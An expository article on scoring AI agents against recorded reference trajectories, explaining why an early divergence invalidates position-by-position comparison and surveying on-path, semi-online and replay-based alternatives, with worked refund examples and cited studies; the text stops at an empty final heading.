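# Comparing AI agents with reference trajectories: why an early divergence breaks the comparison, and what the alternatives measure

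## What a reference trajectory is and how agents are scored against it

A reference trajectory is a recorded run of a task, usually by a person or an agent that succeeded, that evaluators use as the standard for judging an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as clicking, typing, calling a piece of software or sending a message, and reads the result of each action before taking the next. Most current agents run on a large language model, and a single task may take them dozens of steps or more. Evaluators therefore want to know more than whether the agent finished, and a reference trajectory lets them compare each step with a run that worked. The comparison becomes difficult once the agent departs from the recording, because it then meets situations that the recording does not contain.

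### The loop and its record

At each step *t*, the agent's environment (a phone, a web shop, a company's order system) is in some state sₜ, which is everything true of it at that moment. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, which shows part of the state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screenshot, which shows the window in front, while the state includes every process running on the machine. The agent then chooses an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a new observation oₜ₊₁.

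One observation rarely tells the agent enough, so it also draws on what came before. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, call this the history. Without the reward signals that their version also carries, it reads

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

The agent's policy π gives the probability of each possible next action given the history, π(aₜ | hₜ). For a language model, the history is roughly the text and images in its context when it chooses an action. The trajectory is the complete record of a run, made up of the agent's actions in order and what it observed after each one.

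Each action depends on the history, which in turn depends on the agent's earlier actions. For example, the agent's first two actions partly determine its third observation.

In an example adapted from Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, Anna asks a home assistant to set the living room to the temperature she likes. In the reference trajectory, the first action looks up Anna's preferences, the observation that follows is an entry reading 23 degrees, and the second action sets the living room to 23. The state includes every thermostat in the house and the preferences of everyone who lives there. The agent sees the request and whatever its look-up returns.

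Tools differ in how much of this they include in a "trajectory". Google Cloud includes only a list of tool calls, which are instructions the agent sends to other software. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes the complete record, with the model's reasoning and all intermediate results. The difference matters because a comparison can use only what both records contain. From two lists of tool calls, an evaluator can tell that both runs set the room to 23, but not what the agent had read before it did so.

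### Where the recordings come from

People supply many reference trajectories. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that runs in the background on an annotator's own computer and records the screen, mouse and keyboard. A single task can produce thousands of tiny signals, so the program merges them into larger actions that an agent could choose. It turns a burst of key presses into one typed string, and a wandering mouse path into one click. It pairs each action with the last distinct frame before the mouse started moving. A frame from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the button, which would reveal the correct action. The collection holds 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps.

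A demonstration can contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues let their annotators make them, because they thought a model could learn from seeing errors identified and corrected. For AgentNetBench, their test set of 100 tasks, they reviewed each task by hand, removed redundant actions and added other valid actions at each step. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) restricted the recording more tightly, allowing annotators only five kinds of action (open, click, scroll, type and stop) for tasks in 674 Chinese Android apps. The annotators also drew a box around everything they clicked, so that an agent's click anywhere inside the box counts as the same action.

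When the environment is a program, its designers can write the solution instead of recording one. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, use declarations of what each tool reads and changes to generate correct runs for a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. *ContractBench* (2026) includes a script for each of its 33 tasks that issues the right sequence of calls, but only to prove that the task is solvable and that the validator accepts a proper solution. Anthropic recommends a "reference solution" for every task for much the same reason. Such a solution becomes a reference trajectory only when someone scores the agent's steps against it.

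The remaining source is earlier runs by agents. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) took runs from the public leaderboards of a family of customer-service benchmarks and kept only those that had solved the task. Developers can do something similar on a small scale with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). According to *Why evaluate agents*, part of the kit's documentation, a developer can talk to an agent, save the session as a test case, and compare later runs with it. The kit can also record a "golden baseline" for checking that an update has not changed the agent's behaviour. The quality of such a baseline depends on how well someone checked it before saving it.

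The natural way to test a recorded run is to replay it. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) applies a strict version of this test to its reference runs, which people and a language model wrote together. Software replayed each run step by step from a freshly reset device, and the run had to pass the benchmark's own verifier. Each run also had to follow from the task and the contents of the device alone, so that nobody could write one by looking at the answer file. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) combines replay with a manual review of all 580 of its test tasks. The reviewers found 101 that needed correction, which suggests that automatic checks miss many errors.

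Replaying a recorded trajectory without error proves only that it is one way to complete the task. Sager and colleagues point out that a recorded dataset shows a single trajectory for each instruction, although several may be possible.

### Why evaluators like them

The most obvious advantage of this method is its low cost, since comparing two lists requires no further call to a language model. LangChain, which publishes open-source software for building and testing agents, describes matching against a hard-coded reference as deterministic, fast and cheap. ADK recommends the method for the automated checks that developers run each time they change their code. By default, ADK requires the tool calls to match completely.

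Some uses of a recording also let the evaluator test an agent without running the environment. Wang and colleagues object that live desktop benchmarks are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, and that each run yields a single noisy verdict. With a recording, the evaluator can score every step. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) used the 100 tasks of AgentNetBench to test how well agents imitate human users, which gave it 1,208 recorded actions to score. A live environment seldom provides that much detail, because it can register that the goal was reached without registering which actions were correct. Testing on a recording is also safer. Annotators can record a task on a real shopping site, where few people would let a half-tested agent act, and an agent that only answers questions about the recording cannot buy anything.

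Sometimes the evaluator cares about the order of the steps itself. LangChain's example is an agent that must look up a policy before it authorises an action.

Anthropic's engineers call checking for an exact sequence of tool calls a common instinct, but they found that it makes tests brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. They advise grading what the agent produced instead. Their own sample test for a customer refund still requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, so they seem to object to prescribing the whole sequence, not to requiring particular steps.

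### Live runs and on-path scoring

Evaluators use reference trajectories in two quite different arrangements, and a reader who sees only a percentage can easily take one for the other.

In a live run, the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. The evaluator compares the agent's trajectory with the reference after the run ends, as the trajectory-matching tools of Google Cloud and LangChain do. The strictest method, position-by-position comparison, checks the agent's step 1 against the reference's step 1, step 2 against step 2, and so on. Both tools also offer looser settings that allow the same calls in a different order or allow extra calls.

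Suppose Anna's assistant opens her housemate Ben's preferences by mistake, reads 19 degrees, and sets the living room to 19. Both steps count as wrong when compared position by position with the reference, even though the second was a sensible response to what the assistant had just read.

In on-path scoring, the evaluator shows the agent the reference history up to each step, asks only for the next action, and compares it with the reference action. The evaluator then discards the agent's action, right or wrong, and adds the reference action and the recorded observation to the history before the next step. In the notation above, with a prime marking anything taken from the recording, a live run draws each action from π(aₜ | hₜ), while on-path scoring draws it from π(aₜ | h′ₜ).

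Under this arrangement the same assistant loses one mark instead of two. It proposes to look up Ben, which the scorer counts as an error. For the second step, the evaluator shows it a history in which somebody has already looked up Anna and found 23 degrees. The assistant proposes 23, which is correct.

Kher and colleagues show the contrast most clearly, because their two arrangements differ only in what goes into the agent's context after each step. In what they call teacher-forcing, they insert the benchmark's correct call in place of the agent's choice, so that a wrong choice at one step cannot corrupt the next. In free-running, they insert the agent's own call, and errors can compound. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) makes the same division for models that click through an annotation program. In one test, the model is given the true history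 and has to produce the next action. In the other, it works in a simulator on its own until it presses "Done" or has used twice as many steps as the reference.

On-path scoring produces a list of answers to separate questions, and there may be no single run in which the agent would have given all of them in sequence. Qu and colleagues state explicitly that the observations are fixed and that each score is conditional on the agent having stayed on the reference path until then. The agent is also given a history it didn't produce, which may omit information it would have had in its own run, such as the reasoning it wrote down at earlier steps.

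Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Qu and colleagues describe on-path scoring as proceeding step by step along the reference, while LangChain uses "step-by-step comparison" for a check on an agent that has run freely. Many authors, including Li and colleagues, call on-path scoring "offline" and live runs "online". But *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, uses "offline" for any evaluation on a fixed set of test cases and extends "online" to monitoring a system already in service. A live run through a fixed test set is therefore "offline" by the survey's definition but "online" by Li and colleagues'. "Closed-loop" is often used for a live run, but Li and colleagues' survey uses "open-loop" for an agent that fixes its whole plan at the outset and ignores what happens afterwards, rather than for on-path scoring. It is safer to ignore the labels and ask whose actions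 produced the history the agent saw when it chose its next action.

### Other ways to score a live run

Evaluators who let the agent run freely do not have to compare its trajectory with the reference position by position. Sequence alignment pairs up the steps of the two trajectories, leaving gaps where one has a step that the other lacks, and scores the pairing with the lowest total penalty. An outcome check tests the final result, such as the agent's answer or whether the software it wrote passes its tests. A state check examines the environment, at the end of the run or at chosen points in it. In Anna's house, it would read the thermostat. Anthropic uses "outcome" for the final state of the environment, so the "outcome verification" in its guide will often be a state check as defined here.

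## Why one early divergence spoils the later comparisons

Anna's assistant lost two marks for one mistake, and the same can happen in any live run that diverges from the reference trajectory. The recording pairs each action with the situation in which somebody took it, but a position-by-position comparison uses only the action.

### A reference action belongs to one situation

A reference trajectory is a list of pairs (h′ₜ, a′ₜ), each consisting of a history and the action that the demonstrator took after it. An evaluator can use a′ₜ to judge the agent's action aₜ if the agent had the same history, that is, if hₜ = h′ₜ. Let the divergence be at step *d*, the first step at which aₜ differs from a′ₜ. If the environment responded to both runs in the same way, the two histories are identical up to and including step *d*. The agent's action at step *d* may also be a good one, but the evaluator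 is at least comparing two actions taken after the same history. From step *d* + 1 onwards, the histories differ. The evaluator can still check whether aₜ equals a′ₜ, but the result no longer shows whether aₜ was a good choice.

Researchers met this problem in parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, years before anyone built agents on language models. Some parsers build their analysis through a series of small actions, and developers used to train them on one standard series per sentence. Goldberg and Nivre (2013) pointed out in *Training deterministic parsers with non-deterministic oracles* that this series is a valid standard only while the parser follows it. They proposed a "dynamic oracle", which supplies the correct actions for any state the parser can reach, including states it reached by mistake. *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack-LSTM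 Parser* (2016) defines an action as optimal if the best analysis the parser can still reach afterwards is no worse than the best it could reach before.

In principle the same definition works for agents. An action is correct if the best result achievable after it is as good as the best achievable before it. A parser's developers can compute this because they know the right analysis and the effect of every action, but few evaluators could do so for an agent that handles customer complaints. A successful reference trajectory gives them only one acceptable action for each situation on its own path.

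Whether the comparison can become valid again depends on what counts as the same situation. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole history as the state, so a divergence is permanent because the differing action stays in the history for the rest of the run. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines the state more loosely. It uses ten purpose-built websites whose software records where the agent is on the site and what information it has uncovered, and it lines up two runs wherever both reach the same state. Two agents that took different routes to the same page can then be compared again if they learned the same things.

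Both definitions have some merit. A language model's next action can depend on anything in its history, but whether that action is appropriate depends mostly on the environment and on what the agent knows. Position-by-position comparison instead treats two situations as the same if they have the same step number.

### Harmless steps, other routes and real errors

A divergence can be a harmless extra step, such as a search that changes nothing, after which the agent carries on as the demonstrator did, one step late. It can also start a different valid route, on which the agent reaches the same result through situations the demonstrator never met. Or it can be a real error, which puts the right result out of reach or leaves damage that the agent has to repair. Only a real error affects later steps in a way that matters to the user, because later actions build on it. But in all three cases,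 the later reference actions can stop matching the agent's situation.

Telling these cases apart requires reading both runs with some understanding of the task, not just checking whether two entries in a list are equal. *SWE-Trail* (2026) gives a language model a successful and an unsuccessful coding run on the same issue and asks for the earliest lasting divergence that was relevant to the outcome. It instructs the model to ignore harmless differences in order, equivalent ways of reading the same information, and changes of wording. A divergence counts if it changes, for example, the agent's working hypothesis, the meaning of its edit or its way of testing the result. The model may also answer that the two runs never reached comparable states.

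### Four runs of a refund

Suppose a customer has two orders, A and B, and asks for a refund on order B, giving its number. A member of staff has recorded a correct run of eight steps. Set beside that recording, four runs by an agent look like this, with matches in bold:

| Position | Reference | Run 1: extra search | Run 2: wrong order | Run 3: shortcut | Run 4: no policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
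| 1 | find_customer | **find_customer** | **find_customer** | get_order(B) | **find_customer** |
| 2 | list_orders | search | **list_orders** | check_policy | **list_orders** |
| 3 | get_order(B) | list_orders | get_order(A) | refund(B) | **get_order(B)** |
| 4 | check_policy | get_order(B) | **check_policy** | update_ticket | get_payment(B) |
| 5 | get_payment(B) | check_policy | get_payment(A) | notify | refund(B) |
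| 6 | refund(B) | get_payment(B) | refund(A) | – | update_ticket |
| 7 | update_ticket | refund(B) | **update_ticket** | – | notify |
| 8 | notify | update_ticket | **notify** | – | – |
| 9 | – | notify | – | – | – |
| Matches | | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

In Run 1, the agent makes one unnecessary search and then does everything the demonstrator did. It scores 1 of 8, because every later action comes one position late. In Run 3, the agent uses the order number in the request to open order B directly, and the order record already contains the payment details. It checks the policy and refunds the right order, but scores 0. In Run 4, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the policy allows it, and scores 3, which is higher than Runs 1 and 3. Run 2 gets the highest score, 5 of 8, even though the agent refunds the wrong order.

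The ranking is reversed because the score depends so heavily on the agent's actions staying aligned with the recording, step by step. In Run 2, the agent replaces actions one for one, so its later actions still line up. In the other three runs, it adds or omits an action, and none of its later actions line up, however sensible they are.

Run 2 also shows that a match after the divergence is no more informative than a mismatch. In its last two steps, the agent updates the ticket and notifies the customer, as the demonstrator did after making the correct refund. The agent gets two marks for these steps, even though it has just made the wrong refund and should be trying to reverse it instead of reporting the job as done.

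The result is even worse if the evaluator compares only tool names, because Run 2 then matches 8 of 8. Evaluators do have a reasonable motive for ignoring arguments, the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 short tasks and compared the runs with one another. The average similarity was 0.87 out of 1 for sequences of tool names but 0.69 for arguments. Many of the differences in arguments were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. An evaluator who ignores arguments no longer penalises an agent for a capital letter, but also can't tell order A from order B.

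### How soon a run stops being comparable

Longer tasks make the problem worse. Suppose that, as long as the agent is still on the reference path, each of its actions matches the reference with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *T* steps match is then pᵀ, which is 7.7% for *p* = 0.95 and *T* = 50.

Step *t* is comparable only if all the steps before it matched, which has probability pᵗ⁻¹. Adding these up gives the average number of comparable steps:

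1 + p + p² + … + pᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − pᵀ) / (1 − p).

With the same figures, the average number of comparable steps is (1 − 0.077) / 0.05, or about 18.5. For the remaining 31.5 steps, nearly two thirds of the run, the evaluator is comparing actions from different situations. Making the task longer hardly increases the average, which can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), or 20 here, so even a 500-step run would have only about 20 comparable steps. Raising *p* to 0.99 more than doubles the average at 50 steps, to 39.5, but the limit is then 100 steps, and a long autonomous run can easily exceed that.

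*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to work out how long a task a model can complete without a mistake. The chance of a run without mistakes falls to *s* after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. Applied to matching, this means that more than half of all runs have diverged by step 14 if *p* is 0.95. The paper explicitly assumes that every step has the same accuracy, independent of the other steps, and that the model never corrects itself.

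Sinha and colleagues' own experiments show that accuracy is not constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Even so, the chance that the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the models' histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. So a real error can do harm both by changing the situation and by making the next error more likely. Models that reason before they answer did not become less accurate when their histories contained errors, so the second harm is less of a worry for newer agents.

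*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that two runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. The study collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check the fixes. It ran three models in two agent programs, ten times per task in each configuration, and located the first token, or fragment of text, at which runs differed. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median was the fifth token. At temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose the most likely token, the median moved only to the 56th, because rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce some randomness.

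A different token sometimes leads to a different action, though an agent can also word its reasoning differently and still issue the same command. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on an issue in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for a particular class, and in the other that it would check the source code. The first wording led it to search a single file and eventually patch the wrong place, while the second led it to search the whole directory and fix the issue correctly. This single pair was chosen as an illustration, so it can't show how common such cases are.

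Results are more mixed when whole actions are compared. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using three tools. By step 2, the runs of Llama 3.1 70B had diverged on 50.5% of the questions, compared with only 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences fell within the first two steps, but even the hard tasks in that study averaged only three tool calls, which leaves little room for a late divergence. *p* evidently varies a great deal with the model, the task and the number of options at each step. Still, an agent that can't reliably reproduce its own successful run is unlikely to reproduce a reference trajectory that came from someone else.

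### The Replay Gap experiment

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) directly measured how much of a recorded run stays the same when a different model takes over. The study covers routers, programs that choose which language model handles each step of a task, usually to save money. Developers often test routers on logs by taking one model's recorded run, supposing that another model had taken over at some step, and assuming that the rest of the run would have been the same. An evaluator who keeps comparing positions after a divergence makes much the same assumption.

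Gonuguntla tested it by forking live runs. The agent was a simple program that lets a model issue shell commands, working on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 50 steps. The two models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, both compressed to run on a single graphics card, and both at temperature 0. For each task:

1. One model ran to the end, which produced the recording.
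2. Gonuguntla chose fork points 30% and 70% of the way through, and at each one started a fresh copy of the environment and re-executed every earlier command.
3. The model that was to continue received the recorded history and carried on live.

In the swap arm the other model took over, while in the control arm the same model continued, to show how far runs drift apart without a change of model. Of the 11,702 commands re-executed to rebuild the environment, only one returned a different code from the original. Six sweeps, each of 30 tasks, yielded 717 scored branches in total.

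The main measure was the share of the recording's remaining steps that came before the first difference. Those are the steps for which the recorded situation occurred.

| Change of model | Fork point | Valid steps after the swap | Valid steps in the same-model control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
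| Large to small | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early swap, the first action differed from the recorded one in 73.9% of branches when the larger model took over from the smaller, and in 76.7% when the smaller took over from the larger. In the controls, where the original model continued, the figures were 35.2% for the small model and 5.6% for the large one. The swap from large to small is the clearer test because the large model rarely departed from its own recording. The small model often did, so randomness accounts for a good part of the difference in the small-to-large swap. Late swaps had a smaller effect in both directions, which Gonuguntla attributes to the new model inheriting work already done.

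In five branches, involving three tasks, the swap changed whether the agent solved the task. This didn't happen in any of the 359 control branches. Gonuguntla also tested a log-based method that predicts the result of a swap from the new model's own separate run on the same task. Its predictions were right 97–100% of the time, but so few runs succeeded that always predicting failure would have been about as accurate. The method missed all three successes that occurred, and both of the successes it predicted were wrong.

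These outcome figures are far too small to give a reliable error rate, and they come from two models in the same family. The models solved only 0–3% of the tasks in their original runs, so most of the recordings were failed attempts rather than reference trajectories in the usual sense. Departing from them may well have been wise, so the divergence figures show only how quickly the recorded situations stop occurring.

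The measure also requires the text of commands to match exactly, so a command that has the same effect but is written differently ends the valid stretch. Two models are likely to write commands differently, and a control with a single model can't remove that difference. The 3.2% therefore probably understates how much of the recording was still relevant. But an evaluator who matches exact commands against a reference will make the same mistake.

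### How errors can compound

A run can diverge early without doing any worse. The worst case is described in research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the imitator's extra losses can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let *e* be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. This is the error rate that on-path scoring estimates. Let the task last *T* steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the imitator's expected total cost and J(π\*) the expert's, then

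J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²e.

Over *T* steps, the probability that the imitator departs from the expert at least once is at most *Te*. After that, it may face situations it wasn't trained on, and it can lose at most 1 per step, or *T* in total. Its expected loss is therefore at most *T*²*e*, the product of the two bounds.

With an error rate of one in a thousand over 50 steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.05 if every mistake stayed isolated, but the bound allows 2.5. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse it. Its formula gives an average of 1.2 mistakes, about half the bound. At an error rate of 5%, the bound is 125, which is useless because a 50-step task can have at most 50 mistakes. So the theorem is a reason not to rely on a low error rate alone, but it doesn't predict how many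 mistakes a typical agent will make.

Recovery can reduce the growth. Suppose that, in any situation the imitator reaches, taking one wrong action and then handing over to the expert would cost at most *u* more than letting the expert act straight away. The bound then becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTe,

which grows only in proportion to *T* if *u* stays small. It does stay small if the expert could get things back to normal within a few steps. For the unnecessary search in Run 1, *u* is at most the cost of one wasted step. For the refund in Run 2, it depends on whether the company can get its money back. If nothing can repair a mistake, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the growth is quadratic again.

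In the bound with recovery, *e* has a different meaning from before. It is now the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. An agent may do well on the expert's path and badly off it, so a good on-path score doesn't guarantee slow growth even where mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, addresses this by letting the imitator act and asking the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. This provides correct actions for situations off the path, which a fixed recording lacks.

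Later work found that training can avoid quadratic growth in loss under some conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed imitators that learn only from recordings, using a training objective based on the log probability they assign to the expert's actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the imitator uses one set of parameters for all steps, the loss for a given number of demonstrations grows at most in proportion to *T*. If the total reward is also fixed regardless of task length, the loss need not grow with *T* at all. These results help developers more than evaluators. Foster and colleagues note that the original bound on total loss, given only an average error rate, can't be improved in general, even in an environment with only three states. An evaluator who knows only that an agent matches 99.9% of reference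 actions therefore can't rule out quadratic growth.

### How long a divergence lasts

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compares an agent's original run on a question with the same agent's run on a rewritten version that has the same answer, and measures whether the second run returns to the original's course after diverging. Its measure, cascade depth, is the number of steps in a row, starting from the first difference, that match none of the later steps of the original run. The count is low for a brief detour and high for a change that alters the rest of the run.

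Zhang and Guo tested whether changes of wording have longer effects than changes of presentation, such as a new layout or an added irrelevant sentence. In 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B, the cascade was 0.17 steps deeper after a change of wording than after a change of presentation. The agent's first action tended to stay the same, but its reasoning became less similar from step 2 onwards, so a check of the first action alone would have missed the change. The agent corrected itself about 2% of the time after either kind of change.

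The difference of 0.17 steps is small, and among the ten other models in the study it was reliable only on school arithmetic problems, not on competition mathematics or questions that require several documents. All of these tasks are short, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that works for hundreds of steps. Zhang and Guo also define cascade depth only for pairs of runs that ended in different answers, which leaves out any divergence from which the agent recovered completely.

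Cascade depth also measures how long a difference stays visible rather than how long it does harm. In the refund example, the agent in Run 2 opens order A and then checks the policy. Because the reference also includes the policy check, a count based on tool calls stops there, before the agent issues the wrong refund. An agent that took a long but good route to the right refund would get a higher count.

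## The case for scoring each step on the reference path, and whether it predicts live success

On-path scoring keeps the agent on the recorded path, so an early mistake can't spoil the later comparisons. But it tests the agent only in situations that someone else reached. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends mainly on how well the scores predict what the agent does in live runs.

### What the scores count

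Qu and colleagues built GUIEvalKit, a toolkit that tests more than 30 models on five collections of recorded phone tasks. Two of its scores, type match and exact match, measure single steps. Type match is the share of steps at which the agent chooses the right kind of action, such as a click or a scroll. Exact match also requires the right details, so a click must land inside the marked box, a scroll must go in the recorded direction, and typed text must match the recorded text. On the Chinese apps that Qu and colleagues recorded themselves, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a model trained for phone tasks, scored 82.8% on type match but only 54.3% on exact match.

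The other two scores concern whole tasks. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, give formulas for them. Let there be *N* tasks, let the recording of task *i* have tᵢ steps, and let sᵢ be the number of steps the agent matches before its first mismatch. Then

progress = (1/N) × (s₁/t₁ + s₂/t₂ + … + s_N/t_N),

and whole-task match is the share of tasks for which sᵢ = tᵢ.

Take the refund recording from the previous section, and suppose an agent gives these answers when the evaluator shows it the reference history at each step:

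| Step | Reference | Agent's answer | Type match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_customer | find_customer | yes | yes |
| 2 | list_orders | get_order(B) | no | no |
| 3 | get_order(B) | get_order(B) | yes | yes |
| 4 | check_policy | check_policy | yes | yes |
| 5 | get_payment(B) | get_payment(A) | yes | no |
| 6 | refund(B) | refund(B) | yes | yes |
| 7 | update_ticket | update_ticket | yes | yes |
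| 8 | notify | notify | yes | yes |

The agent's type match is 7 of 8 and its exact match is 6 of 8. Its progress is 1 of 8 because the first mismatch comes at step 2, and its whole-task match is 0. All four figures come from the same eight answers, so a reader needs to know which one a percentage refers to. Whole-task match is especially strict on long tasks because it falls with length in the same way as pᵀ in the previous section.

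### What a fixed history makes possible

Recording a task costs money once, and reusing the recording costs very little. Wang and colleagues paid annotators about $20,000 to record some 22,000 desktop tasks, or less than a dollar each. Checking a test task by hand costs more, but an evaluator can then test every new model on it without installing any of the applications.

The results are also easier to repeat. Wang and colleagues ran one of their smaller models 16 times on OSWorld, a live benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, at temperature 0 and from almost identical starting states. A single attempt solved 20.1% of the tasks, but the model solved 38.6% at least once in the 16 attempts. Differences as small as the system date were enough to make runs diverge. On a recording, the screen is always the same. The model's answer may still vary, but the evaluator can measure this by repeating the question.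 Qu and colleagues collected 512 answers from each of three models at each of 3,438 recorded steps, or about 1.8 million per model. To do this live, they would have had to return a phone to the same state 512 times for every step.

Testing on live systems also requires supervision. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, ran four web agents on real websites and checked every action for safety before letting the agent carry it out. They left out tasks that required logging in, to comply with user agreements.

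On-path scores are probably most useful for finding which kinds of step the agent gets wrong. For example, UI-TARS-72B-SFT, another model built for operating screens, had an exact-match score of 95.1% on one collection of phone tasks when each step came with its own instruction, and 79.4% when the model had only the overall goal. Most of its mismatches in the goal-only setting therefore came from choosing what to do next rather than carrying it out.

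Developers also use this step-by-step detail in training. A weak agent rarely succeeds in live runs, so a reward that depends on success gives it little to learn from. In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded their agent first for single steps on recordings and later for complete live tasks.

Restoring the history also separates late failures caused by hard steps from those caused by the agent's earlier mistakes. Qu and colleagues found that exact match declined gradually on longer tasks even though the evaluator corrected every mismatch. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general-purpose model, got worse from about step 5, while two models specialised in phone interfaces maintained their scores for longer. In a live run, this decline would be mixed with the effects of earlier errors.

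### Situations the agent may never reach

On-path exact match estimates the probability that the agent would repeat the demonstrator's action after the demonstrator's history, π(a′ₜ | h′ₜ), averaged over the recorded steps. But someone who wants to use the agent needs to know whether its actions are good after the histories it produces itself.

In the refund example, the agent's answer at step 2 counted as an error, although it was sensible because the customer had given the order number. At step 5, the agent made a real error by asking for the payment details of order A, but the evaluator removed the consequences by giving it those of order B before asking for step 6. In a live run, the agent would have received order A's details. It might have noticed the mistake and looked up the right ones, or it might have sent the money to the wrong card. On-path scoring gives the agent the same mark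 whether or not it would have recovered, because the recording has no step that follows this mistake.

Even when the agent agrees with the demonstrator at every step, the recorded history may lack the agent's own notes, such as a price it wrote down at step 3 to use at step 9.

Researchers have proposed repairs for each of these faults.

### Accepting several actions

The simplest fix is to list more than one correct action for a step, as Wang and colleagues did for AgentNetBench. Their scoring also allows for small differences. For example, the score for typed text depends on how many characters differ from the reference. But an agent must declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

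If the refund recording listed get_order(B) as an alternative at step 2, the agent's exact match would rise from 6 to 7 of 8, and its progress from 1 to 4 of 8. The agent's real error at step 5 would still count against it.

This repair corrects the mark, but the evaluator still continues from the recorded path. After accepting get_order(B), it shows the agent a history in which somebody listed all the orders, and then asks for the next action. The agent can earn a second mark for opening order B, which it had already proposed. To follow the alternative properly, the evaluator would need to know what the agent would have seen next, which the recording doesn't contain. Recording every route soon becomes impractical, since two good actions at each of ten steps already allow 1,024 sequences. Annotators can also list only the alternatives they think of, so an agent with an unusual but effective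 method still loses marks.

### Keeping the agent's own history

Lu and colleagues deal with the unfamiliar history. Their measure, Semi-Online Performance (SOP), works as follows:

1. The evaluator shows the agent the first recorded screen and asks for an action.
2. If the action matches the reference, the evaluator adds the agent's own action and reasoning to the history and shows the next recorded screen.
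3. At the first mismatch, the evaluator stops and counts the steps matched so far.

The final SOP score is the average of progress and whole-task match. Every history in this procedure is one the agent could have produced in a live run, if the app behaves as it did during the recording. SOP stops where the recording no longer applies, much as Gonuguntla's Replay Gap study counted only the steps before the first difference.

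The drawback is that the evaluator discards the rest of the recording. UI-S1-7B, the model Lu and colleagues trained, averaged 32.4% progress, so roughly two thirds of a typical recording contributed nothing to its score. A harmless extra step also ends the test, just as a fatal mistake does.

Qu and colleagues' version, semi-online evaluation (SOEval), continues after a mismatch. While the agent matches the reference, the evaluator keeps the agent's own actions and reasoning in the history, as in SOP. If the agent gets a step wrong, the evaluator adds the reference action instead, without the agent's reasoning, and moves to the next recorded screen. The agent therefore answers every step, and its reasoning from the steps it got right remains in the history.

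This raised the average exact match of each of the eight models Qu and colleagues list, by 0.05 to 3.66 percentage points. Most of the improvement came at steps where a model's answers had varied between attempts. Models became slightly less reliable at steps they had consistently got right. GUI-Owl-7B, one of the phone models, did better as more of the history came from its own earlier answers, especially in the most recent steps. So ordinary on-path scores seem slightly too low for some models because the history is in someone else's words.

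After a mismatch, though, SOEval again shows the agent a history that it wouldn't have produced. Lu and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained their agent on recordings. The trained agent completed 34.0% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a live benchmark of 116 phone tasks, when they inserted only the correct action, but 24.6% when they also inserted reasoning written by another model. This experiment was about training, not evaluation, but it is a reason to keep other models' reasoning out of a repaired history.

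### Reweighting recorded runs

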